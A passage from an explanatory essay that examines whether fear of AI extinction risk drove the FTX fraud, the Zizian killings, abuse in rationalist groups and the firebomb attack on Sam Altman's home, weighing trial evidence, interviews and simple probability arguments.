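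Probability theory forbids this. A claim H is true either together with an observation E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is a person's confidence now. The right side is the average of what her confidence will be after she looks, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If one result would lower her confidence, the other must raise it. LessWrong writers call this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and mathematicians call it the law of total expectation. The two changes need not be the same size, since a small chance of strong evidence in one direction can balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

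Take a critic who gives the AI risk claim a probability of 50 percent. She sees a 20 percent chance that some believer will commit violence for the cause this year, and says that this would lower her confidence to 40 percent. A peaceful year must then raise it to 52.5:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 52.5% = 50%

If she insists that a peaceful year would also lower her confidence, say to 45 percent, the average is

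0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 45% = 44%

She would then know in January that she would be less convinced by December whatever happened, so her confidence in the claim should already be 44 percent. A peaceful year would raise it slightly from there.

She can keep both charges only by dividing the peaceful outcome in two. Violence and business as usual would then both count against the claim, while lawful protest that requires personal sacrifice would count for it. If she gives these three outcomes chances of 10, 60 and 30 percent, and keeps her confidence at 40 percent after violence and 45 percent after business as usual, then seeing such protest has to raise her confidence to about 63 percent. She would have to treat O'Callahan's resignation as evidence that AI is dangerous, which she probably did not intend.

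The two charges can also be true of different people. Gizmodo's writer thinks that executives used the warnings partly as a sales tactic and that some listeners then took them dangerously seriously. Those claims are consistent, but they are complaints about executives and their audience and don't show whether the warnings are correct. A commentary in Dossier accuses those who fear AI of building an ideology "with no logical ceiling on justified action", which is an attack on a view that guides what people do.

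If the advocates' defenders count Coxon's resignation as evidence that he was sincere, they must also count Hubinger's decision to stay as slight evidence that Hubinger is not. The evidence is slight because few people resign, whatever they believe.

Each charge, if stated consistently, can be tested. If the warnings are marketing, private messages should be calmer than public statements, and the warnings should fade once they start to cost money. The lawsuit against OpenAI may make some of those messages public. Serazio's best evidence is the timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings. But he also notes that industry figures gave very similar warnings in March 2023, before most of the money arrived.

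Prasad, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, suggests that the companies might want regulation because it would eliminate their competitors. If so, they should favour paperwork that small firms can't afford and oppose limits on the largest systems. Leaders who sincerely feel trapped in a race should welcome such limits, as long as the limits apply to everyone.

If the fanaticism charge is right, violence will be more common among people who are more certain of doom, but they need not all be violent. Believers have practical as well as moral reasons for restraint, since, as Goedecke says, nobody can bomb every data centre in the world.

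### Climate scientists in large houses

Audiences punish speakers who don't follow their own advice. For *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber asked each of 3,646 Americans recruited online to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher told his audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and recommended one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone in the audience then asked about the researcher's own home. In half of the versions it was modest and efficient, and in the other half it was large, with a high energy bill.

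On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. Part of this drop was automatic, because one of the scale's six items was whether his behaviour matched his advice. But even if every participant had moved from the highest rating to the lowest on that item, the average would have fallen by only 0.33, so they must also have trusted him less in other ways.

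Support for the policies fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies, when the researcher had the large home. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, was only 0.07 points lower, which could easily be chance. In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, a researcher who had cut back on flying or home energy was about as credible as one who had always lived modestly. The participants were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and they were judging an imaginary man, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real scandal.

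In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Attari concluded that climate researchers, including herself and her coauthors, should reduce their own carbon footprints. That is sensible advice for anyone who wants to persuade the public, including AI executives. But a large house is poor evidence that a climate scientist is lying. Attari and colleagues note that most climate scientists have significantly larger carbon footprints than the general public because of the way their profession works. If a large footprint proved disbelief, most climate scientists would not believe in global warming, but temperature measurements would still show that the planet is warming.

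### If the warnings were insincere

If every executive who ever warned of extinction from AI turned out to have been pretending, readers would set aside their testimony, like the jury with the lying witness, and rely on the other evidence, such as the logs of the Hugging Face attack and AI Impacts' survey.

A critic could make a stronger argument only by showing that the executives privately think the danger is imaginary. They see unreleased systems before anyone else does, so emails showing that they held this view would be expert opinion against the AI risk claim and a reason for readers to lower their estimates of the risk. Their careers can't show that they hold this view, because people who think the danger is real also take those jobs.

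Proving that advocates are sincere would not do much to support their claim either. Prasad says he has "no doubt of the sincerity" of people who predict that AI will kill everyone, or of those who predict that it will cure cancer in five years. He also remembers equally sincere scientists wrongly predicting that by 2015 doctors would be using genetic tests to choose their patients' blood pressure pills.

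## Whether beliefs about AI risk led to the FTX fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried stole from his customers while giving money to people who worry about AI risk, and critics often treat beliefs about AI risk as a cause of the theft. To show this, they would need a reason to think he would have been less likely to steal if he had held different beliefs. His 2023 trial produced a lot of evidence about how he thought, but the jury had to decide only whether he had committed fraud, not why.

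### From animal welfare to a 25-year sentence

In 2012 Bankman-Fried was a vegan physics student at MIT who was thinking of working in animal welfare. He was already a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much well-being they produce. That year William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism, met him and told him about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried spent about three years as a trader at the Wall Street firm Jane Street, reportedly giving away around half his pay. He founded Alameda Research in 2017 to trade cryptocurrency, and opened FTX in 2019.

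An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' deposits safe, but FTX let Alameda spend them. Gary Wang, who wrote much of FTX's software, testified that in 2019 he changed the code so that Alameda, unlike other customers, could have a negative balance. Many customers also sent dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, lenders asked Alameda for their money back, and it repaid them largely with FTX customers' money.

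By then Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sam Bankman-Fried*, an interview from that year, advertised his plan to give $100 million to work on AI and pandemic risk within the year. The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had reportedly committed about $160 million by September, some of it for AI safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $6.5 million from FTX. Bankman-Fried also led a $500 million investment in Anthropic, for a stake of about 13.6 percent according to Mint's *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*.

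In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Binance, a rival exchange, announced it would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits while Bankman-Fried assured them that their money was safe, and within days FTX was bankrupt. The Future Fund's staff resigned. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, promised to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

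A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him in March 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand, so his account of his motives needs support from other evidence.

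Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), it held that moving the deposits to Alameda was already fraud, even if he sincerely expected to repay them. He petitioned the Supreme Court in September, and The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reported that the Court would probably decide by the end of the year whether to hear the case. He has also asked Trump for a pardon.

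The courts could ignore whether Bankman-Fried meant to repay the money, but it matters for understanding his motive. Someone who steals for a cause doesn't expect to return the money, whereas Bankman-Fried insists that he always expected FTX to be able to pay. If that is true, he was gambling with the deposits, which he had no right to do, and thought he would win.

### Five ways a worldview could cause a fraud

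The claim that Sam Bankman-Fried's worldview caused the fraud could mean at least five different things. The most direct is that his motive for stealing was to get money to protect humanity from AI. If so, we would expect him to have taken up the cause before the theft began, and a large part of the stolen money to have gone to it. There might also be messages in which he weighed his customers' losses against the good he could do.

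The worldview might instead have removed a restraint. Bankman-Fried could have wanted the money for any reason, including vanity, and reasoned his way out of the scruples that stop most people. If so, colleagues should remember him dismissing ordinary moral rules, and this would be stronger evidence if he did it before the fraud.

Effective altruism may instead have attracted people who already liked to gamble. In that case, Sam Bankman-Fried would have had his appetite for risk before he joined the movement, and the more cautious recruits would have tended to leave his companies.

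Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation for altruism might also have won him the trust that let the fraud grow. One could test this by asking investors, employees and customers why they didn't check. This explanation would hold equally well if his altruism was entirely insincere.

Finally, Bankman-Fried might have used the worldview as an excuse afterwards. If so, he would have given noble reasons only after making the decisions they were supposed to explain, and those reasons would probably have changed with his audience.

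Several of these explanations could be true together. Someone already inclined to take big risks could join a movement that admired bold bets, become less scrupulous there, and benefit from its good reputation.

### Testimony about rules and risk

The strongest evidence that Bankman-Fried had lost a moral restraint came from Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who ran Alameda. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work. She said the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever produced the greatest good, and that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal.

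Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a light sentence, which she got (two years). Saying that a persuasive boss had worn down her conscience helped her. But prosecutors had plenty of evidence of the fraud without her account of his philosophy, so she had little need to invent it.

Her testimony about his appetite for risk is easier to check, because he had described it in public. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), recorded ten months before the collapse, Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Cowen asked whether he would play, and then keep playing, double or nothing. Apart from a technical caveat, Bankman-Fried said yes. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by slightly more than one:

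0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but the chance that any are left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would probably end up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried replied that he might end up with something enormously valuable.

He applied similar reasoning to money. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that people who spend money on themselves soon run out of good uses for it, but that donors hardly do, at least with the amounts one person can earn. He concluded that donors should accept long odds if the expected total is higher. The site's introduction to the interview called this approach rational, but the interviewer withdrew that endorsement after FTX collapsed.

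According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried also took such bets in practice. In 2021 he asked her what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into start-ups and other long-term investments. She worked out that if the market fell and lenders recalled their loans, Alameda could not repay them without using FTX customers' money. He made the investments anyway. Her story, if accurate, is better evidence of his willingness to take such bets than the Earth-doubling game, because he was risking real money that belonged to other people.

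At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried would "flip a coin" to decide whether life on earth went on. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) set the remark beside the passage from Cowen's own interview with Bankman-Fried. Kaplan's opinion deserves respect because he had watched Bankman-Fried testify, but it adds little new evidence. He had heard about the coin from Ellison at the trial, and he was judging how dangerous Bankman-Fried might be in future, not what had caused the fraud.

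What people say about a hypothetical bet may not match what they would do. In November 2026 Bankman-Fried discussed Cowen's bet again in a series of phone calls from prison with Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster. According to Shapira's summary in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s P(Doom) REVEALED!*, he said he would refuse a real version because winning might only bring a good future a little sooner, while losing would be permanent. He was seeking a pardon at the time, which gave him good reason to sound careful. Still, his answer is a standard argument for worrying about extinction, and a person whose main concern is preventing extinction should be among the last to accept the bet.

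### Recruits, investors and customers

The evidence on selection is mixed, because effective altruism seems to have supplied both people who tolerated Bankman-Fried's gambling and some of the first to object to it. Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of the three deputies who pleaded guilty and testified against him, had been active in the movement before they joined Alameda. But several of the people who walked out of Alameda in 2018 were effective altruists too. After they left, the people who remained minded the gambling less, as would probably have happened at any firm with such a founder.

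The evidence that the movement's good opinion helped Bankman-Fried is stronger. In March 2022 MacAskill wrote to Elon Musk to suggest him as a partner in buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill said he did and mentioned Bankman-Fried's dedication to humanity's long-term future. Reporters wrote admiring profiles of the billionaire who drove a Toyota and planned to give his fortune away, and Sequoia published one too.

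FTX's Super Bowl advertising and its endorsements from Tom Brady, Stephen Curry and Larry David, all mentioned by the Associated Press, probably brought in far more customer deposits than the Future Fund did. Most people who open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange want to trade cryptocurrency. The movement's trust helped Bankman-Fried more with employees, journalists and people like Musk, who might otherwise have asked harder questions.

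### The messages to Kelsey Piper

A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and effective altruist. The New Republic's writer relied on this exchange to argue that his altruism was a front. Piper reminded Bankman-Fried that he had said that summer that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and he took this back. She asked whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was a lot of it but not all. He said he had needed to be good at talking about ethics because reputations partly depend on it, and described a game in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them.

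The exchange doesn't quite establish that Bankman-Fried had only ever pretended to be an altruist. If he had, his professed worldview could have helped him win trust, but it couldn't have motivated the fraud or helped him excuse it to himself. Two weeks later he told an interviewer that he had been mocking the things companies do to look good, and that he really did care about causes such as malaria and pandemics. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he had also written the original messages late at night and under great strain, to someone he seems to have regarded as a friend, and people in that state exaggerate.

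Bankman-Fried's messages are also more consistent with Ellison's testimony than the cynical reading suggests. In them, he disowned the rule that good ends don't excuse bad means. A utilitarian who privately thought such rules were nonsense, but knew that the public liked them, would also have had to pretend to accept them. He could therefore have sincerely cared about the greater good while being insincere about the rules.

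Bankman-Fried still professes altruistic aims in prison, where doing so brings him little benefit. BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Comeback?* reports that he told Goldfine he wants to earn money again after his release so that he can donate it. He could be putting on an act to win a pardon, but he has presented himself this way since he was a student.

### Executives who never did the sum

MacAskill first reacted to the collapse by condemning any effective altruist who thinks that ends justify the means. By 2024 he had come to doubt that Bankman-Fried had reasoned that way at all. He argued that the fraud made no sense as a calculation for the greater good. FTX was already making Bankman-Fried one of the largest donors in the world, and discovery was bound to destroy both the money and the reputation of everything he had funded. The bookkeeping was also so chaotic that nobody could have worked out what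 was at stake. (Bankman-Fried told Piper that $8 billion had gone astray through bad labelling in the accounts.)

MacAskill drew on *Why They Do It* (2016), for which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School interviewed and corresponded with nearly fifty convicted executives, including Bernard Madoff. Most of them told Soltes that they had hardly thought about the gains from crime or the chance of prison. He had expected them to have weighed one against the other, as economists often assume. Instead, they made a doubtful decision quickly, under pressure and in the middle of other work, and when nothing bad happened, the next one was a little easier. The victims were far away and often unknown to them, so they didn't have the uneasy feeling that stops most people from taking a wallet off a table.

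Parts of the FTX story fit this pattern well. The code that let Alameda run a negative balance could have seemed like a technical convenience when Wang wrote it. Wang testified that he later found Alameda had overdrawn more than FTX had earned in revenue. He also testified that Bankman-Fried told him not to worry because Alameda's FTT would cover it. The largest withdrawals came in mid-2022, when the alternative was to let Alameda fail.

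An obvious weakness of Soltes's evidence is that it comes from men explaining their own crimes. A convict who says "I never thought about it" sounds better than one who says "I thought I would get away with it". Bankman-Fried was also an unusual executive. He had been a professional trader and talked about expected value constantly, and in Ellison's story about the $3 billion he asked for an analysis, received it and took the risk. MacAskill had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give and advised the Future Fund without pay, so he has an interest in an explanation in which his philosophy is not to blame. Soltes had no such interest, since his book came out three years before FTX existed.

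MacAskill's argument also falls slightly short. He shows that stealing was a bad bet for a utilitarian, but a utilitarian could still have made it. Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried did calculate. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports Kaplan saying that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and made "a very bad bet" on not being caught. But that calculation was about his own safety and requires no theory of the greater good.

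Drift and lost scruples may have worked together. A person who drifts into fraud passes several points where he could stop. If he thinks other people's deposits are not his to spend, he has a reason to stop at the first one, before he has worked out whether the plan will succeed. If he regards that rule as a superstition, he has to notice that the plan is bad, while under pressure and surrounded by admirers. On this account, which seems to fit the evidence best, Bankman-Fried's view of rules left him with less to stop him, though he never decided to rob his customers for humanity's sake.

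### The same fraud for malaria

AI plays no part in this account, and the case that AI risk in particular motivated the fraud is weak. Wang changed the code more than two years before the Future Fund opened. The fund's $160 million and the $500 million for Anthropic together equal about 8 percent of the $8 billion that customers lost. Even that figure overstates how much of the lost money went to AI, because the fund also paid for other causes and some of the money may have been honestly earned. FTX reportedly had about $1 billion in revenue in 2021, so Bankman-Fried could have made grants on the Future Fund's scale without stealing anything. He may have wanted to give away far more later, but nobody has published a message in which he weighed customers' deposits against the danger from AI. He told his staff to use auto-deleting messages, however, so the lack of such a message is weaker evidence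 than it would otherwise be.

Of Bankman-Fried's purchases, the stake in Anthropic is the one his fear of AI most likely influenced. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall* says that part of the missing customer money went into Anthropic. In an interview with The Economist's podcast, relayed in newmoney's *Σαμ Μπάνκμαν Φριντ*, he said he had made several investments, including that one, partly for ideological reasons. So his beliefs about AI probably influenced how he spent some of the money. The stake was also one of his better investments, since FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold it for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors. Kaplan was unimpressed by such gains and compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins.

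If Bankman-Fried had cared only about malaria, his view of rules would have let him justify the theft just as easily. GiveWell's estimates imply that distributing bed nets saves a life for roughly $5,000. If that cost held, $8 billion would save 1.6 million people. Anyone prepared to trade other people's savings for lives would find that persuasive, whatever they believed about AI. Bankman-Fried could have felt the same urgency, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. And a billionaire who buys bed nets would probably win at least as much trust as one who pays for AI research, since more people understand what the nets do.

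Malaria might even have given him a better argument for gambling. How much risk a donor should take depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, and that happens sooner in a small field. Suppose, as a rough model, that the benefit of adding X dollars to a field that already has F dollars is

benefit = ln(1 + X / F)

Compare a certain $1 billion with a 10 percent chance of $15 billion. For a small field like AI safety, with an assumed $0.5 billion already available, the results are

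certain gift: ln(1 + 1 / 0.5) = 1.10

gamble: 0.1 × ln(1 + 15 / 0.5) = 0.34

The certain gift is about three times as good. For global health as a whole, assuming existing funds of $50 billion, they are

certain gift: ln(1 + 1 / 50) = 0.020

gamble: 0.1 × ln(1 + 15 / 50) = 0.026

Now the gamble is better by about a third. A donor who cared only about AI safety and understood this should have been more careful with his fortune than one who cared about global health.

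AI risk could be a worse influence than malaria mainly because the stakes are higher. If a catastrophe would cost trillions of future lives, a utilitarian could use even a tiny reduction in its probability to excuse almost any crime, whereas the number of people who can die of malaria is limited. This difference might matter to someone contemplating a crime so terrible that saving 1.6 million lives would not seem to justify it. But saving that many people would already have seemed enough to justify taking deposits from cryptocurrency traders.

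Epidemiologists have a simple measure of how much of an outcome depends on one factor. If p₁ is the probability of the outcome with the factor and p₀ the probability without it, then

share that depends on the factor = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a founder with all of Bankman-Fried's traits and beliefs had a 10 percent chance of committing such a fraud. If caring about malaria instead of AI would have lowered it to 9 percent, only a tenth of the risk depended on his concern about AI. If a firm belief that customers' money was off limits would have lowered it to 2 percent, four fifths depended on his view of rules. With an ordinary appetite for risk, the chance might have been 4 percent, so three fifths depended on his appetite for risk. These shares add up to more than one because a fraud may need several conditions at once. All the numbers are guesses, but a critic who blames the fraud on concern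 about AI risk has to argue that this concern made fraud much more likely, and the evidence from the trial is mostly about Bankman-Fried's view of rules and appetite for risk.

Other cryptocurrency founders committed fraud without claiming to be protecting the world from AI. Alex Mashinsky of the lending company Celsius and Do Kwon of Terra both pleaded guilty to fraud after their ventures collapsed in the same year as FTX.

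## Whether beliefs about AI risk led to violence and abuse

The killings linked to the Zizians and the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home are more obviously connected to AI risk than the FTX fraud is. The Zizians came out of the rationalist community and shared its interest in AI, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had written about human extinction. But courts have not yet decided what most of the accused did, and people who fear AI can be violent for other reasons.

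### The Zizians in court

Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger authorities describe as the group's leader. Her lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

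Six deaths have been linked to the Zizians. In 2022 several members allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, their landlord in California. Lind survived, but Emma Borhanian, a member, died. On New Year's Eve that year, at least two people entered the Pennsylvania home of Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, and shot them dead. In January 2025 someone killed Lind, who was the main witness against his alleged attackers. Days later, David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, another Zizian, died in a shoot-out during a traffic stop in Vermont.

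The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven Zizians were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. Later reports mention new charges and suspended cases, but no convictions.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
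| Maximilian Snyder | Killing of Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Suri Dao | The 2022 attack on Lind | Denies guilt; case on hold for competency hearings in February 2026 |
| Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; gun and drug offences in Maryland | Murder charges date from June 2026; denies killing them |
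| Jack LaSota | Possession of guns while a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty; in custody in November 2026 |
| Daniel Blank | Gun and drug offences in Maryland | Case suspended by November 2026 |

Moise (2026) points out in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that prosecutors have not charged LaSota over any of the deaths. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself in the gun case. On November 24 a judge refused to release her before trial, as Ngo reported in an openly hostile article, *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*.

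None of the victims had anything to do with AI. In the Pennsylvania murders, for example, the prosecutor described a family quarrel. Michelle Zajko had cut herself off from her parents, and they died hours after her mother texted that she was sorry about the rift. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that shell casings found behind Zajko's house in Vermont matched those at the scene, though the prosecutor said "we don't have a smoking gun". If beliefs about AI contributed to any of the six deaths, they must have done so indirectly, by changing how members of the group thought.

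### A rule for answering threats

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025) examines influences of that kind. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with the Zizians, Leverage Research, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus and similar groups, and talked to people who knew the community in its early days.

Brennan blames the Zizians' violence on an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. Some rationalists think a person should choose a general policy, taking into account that others may predict it. For example, a family known never to pay ransoms gives kidnappers less reason to take its children. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that a person should always escalate when threatened.

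A little algebra shows how much that policy has to achieve. Let c be the cost of giving in to a threat and C the cost of fighting. Let p₁ be the chance of facing a threat for someone who gives in, and p₂ the chance for someone who always fights. Fighting is the better policy only if

p₂ × C < p₁ × c

Suppose giving in to a threat does a person 1 unit of harm, fighting does 200, and a person who gives in faces a 50 percent chance of a threat each year. A reputation for fighting would have to reduce that chance to below 0.25 percent for the person to be better off. An agent who stops a car in Vermont has never heard of the driver's policy of fighting, so the policy doesn't deter the agent, and the driver only suffers the greater harm.

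The inequality has no term for AI, and a person can believe that AI is dangerous without accepting any theory about threats. Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey have probably never come across this one. But a critic can fairly say that the Zizians might never have come across the idea outside a community worried about AI, since rationalists became interested in this branch of decision theory partly because AI programs might be able to predict one another by reading each other's code.

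Brennan has two good reasons for taking the theory seriously as a cause. The Zizians argued for it coherently for years before anyone was violent. Before his arrest, Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading her blog, so sleep deprivation or personal pressure can't easily explain what he is accused of doing. Yet the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of its inner life "inherently speculative", but a few lines later describes the evidence as unequivocal. If Snyder did kill Lind, he may also have had the ordinary motive of silencing a witness.

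### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Brennan had better access to people from the other two groups. Leverage Research tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to be truthful and then said what she believed. A woman who was briefly annoyed with her partner might report that she didn't love him, and leave him. When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers took up bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually rival factions were fighting each other with occult rituals. People who had been there told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer, since a trainer who broke a colleague down in a six-hour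 session might herself be losing sleep over panic attacks from sessions she had been put through.

Black Lotus did have a dominant leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan calls an "alleged rapist". He taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and one interviewee thought this did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs. He also convinced some people that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to help him was therefore worth making. The allegations about Leverage and Black Lotus come mainly from people who were involved, and neither case seems to have led to criminal charges.

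Scholars who study abusive groups often treat a group's beliefs as excuses, and think the real control comes from isolation, threats or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that this was wrong in their case, and that the beliefs were the core of the problem.

Few of the beliefs they described were about AI. Besides the rule about threats and the two theories of psychology, Brennan blames two habits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. The other is "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even if that requires breaking rules. Someone with both habits can do a lot of damage if she starts from a wrong idea.

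Beliefs about AI played a part mainly by making people feel that everything was at stake. Many rationalists expected AI to cause human extinction unless people made heroic efforts, but few had the skills to help. Brennan thinks many of them kept up exhausting conversations about their own minds because they believed that their depression or procrastination was stopping them from saving the world. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that such stakes make small things seem very big, but can also make a gunfight with the police feel no more extraordinary than an argument about the dishes.

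Jessica Taylor, a researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, described another effect of believing in AI risk. People who think society is making a mistake as bad as building self-improving AI may stop trusting its experts on anything else and decide to work things out for themselves. Some can't, and end up deferring to an unusual authority instead of the usual ones. The belief could have this effect even if it is true.

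But belief in the same stakes helped at least one person. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Inside Leverage, the group working to launch a cryptocurrency was more functional than those that spent ten hours at a time examining each other's minds. Brennan concludes that groups with a practical task in the outside world stayed fairly healthy. If so, a group's daily activities affected its health more than its members' fear of AI did.

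Brennan also gives much weight to isolation, insecurity and manipulation. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated each other and relied on the organisation for food, housing and a kind of therapy. Many members of the worst groups had nowhere else to go because they were mentally ill, were short of money, or were transgender people whose families had rejected them. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask other people to talk to the objector, and if three of them took the objector's side, he sent a fourth.

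Ten people are too few to separate these causes. Brennan gives no exact count, but if seven of the ten blamed beliefs, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, even in a random sample. The sample was far from random, since it included Brennan's exes and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These connections probably made people more candid. But the interviewees also belonged to or knew a culture that prizes ideas, so they may have been inclined to explain behaviour by ideas. It is also less humiliating to say that you followed an argument too far than to admit that you were lonely and someone used you.

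### Harassment in effective altruism

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected with effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Some of them blamed the movement's culture, in which the same men might be a woman's colleagues, housemates and possible funders. They also said that people had used the movement's language of rationality to press them into polyamorous relationships. One of the men TIME described but did not name identified himself, apologised and resigned from the board of a leading effective altruist charity.

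Beliefs about AI have no evident role in these accounts. A woman may keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct because she thinks his work is too important to disrupt. Someone who thinks he is preventing extinction can exploit that, but so can a priest or the head of a children's hospital. The women's complaints are a serious charge against the people involved and those who handled complaints badly, but they aren't evidence about AI.

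### The firebomb at Altman's gate

The attack on Altman is much more directly connected to fear of AI. Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco house, setting fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, a man appeared at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to the federal complaint described in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

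California prosecutors charged him with crimes including attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and he could face life in prison if convicted. He also faces federal charges over the firebomb. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

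His writings, if authentic, are strong evidence of his motive. The police say he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an essay he had published online, "A Eulogy for Man", in which he blames the danger on "a few insecure men at the top" and praises a figure called the Warrior, who is willing to die and to kill for his ideas.

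His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says that he had advocated peaceful measures and that the attack came from a mental health crisis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports her claim that he had acute psychosis. The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which some defendants receive treatment instead of a trial, though Ward was not asking for it at that stage. His parents say he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. The FBI stresses that he planned the attack and travelled from Texas to carry it out, but people with psychosis can also plan and travel.

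The prosecution and the defence may each be right about part of the cause. Delusions often take their content from whatever frightens people at the time, so illness could explain why he acted at all, and his fear of AI could explain why he chose Altman. In another decade he might have fixated on something else, but he probably would not have gone to Altman's house if he had not been afraid of AI. Of the cases critics cite, this is the one in which the AI risk claim itself is most likely to have influenced what someone did.

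Early reports called Moreno-Gama a follower of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI replied that he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other role. In December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI has an interest in playing down the connection, but its account seems more credible because it volunteered that a moderator had started deleting his messages after the attack and stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

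### Whether extinction warnings invite violence

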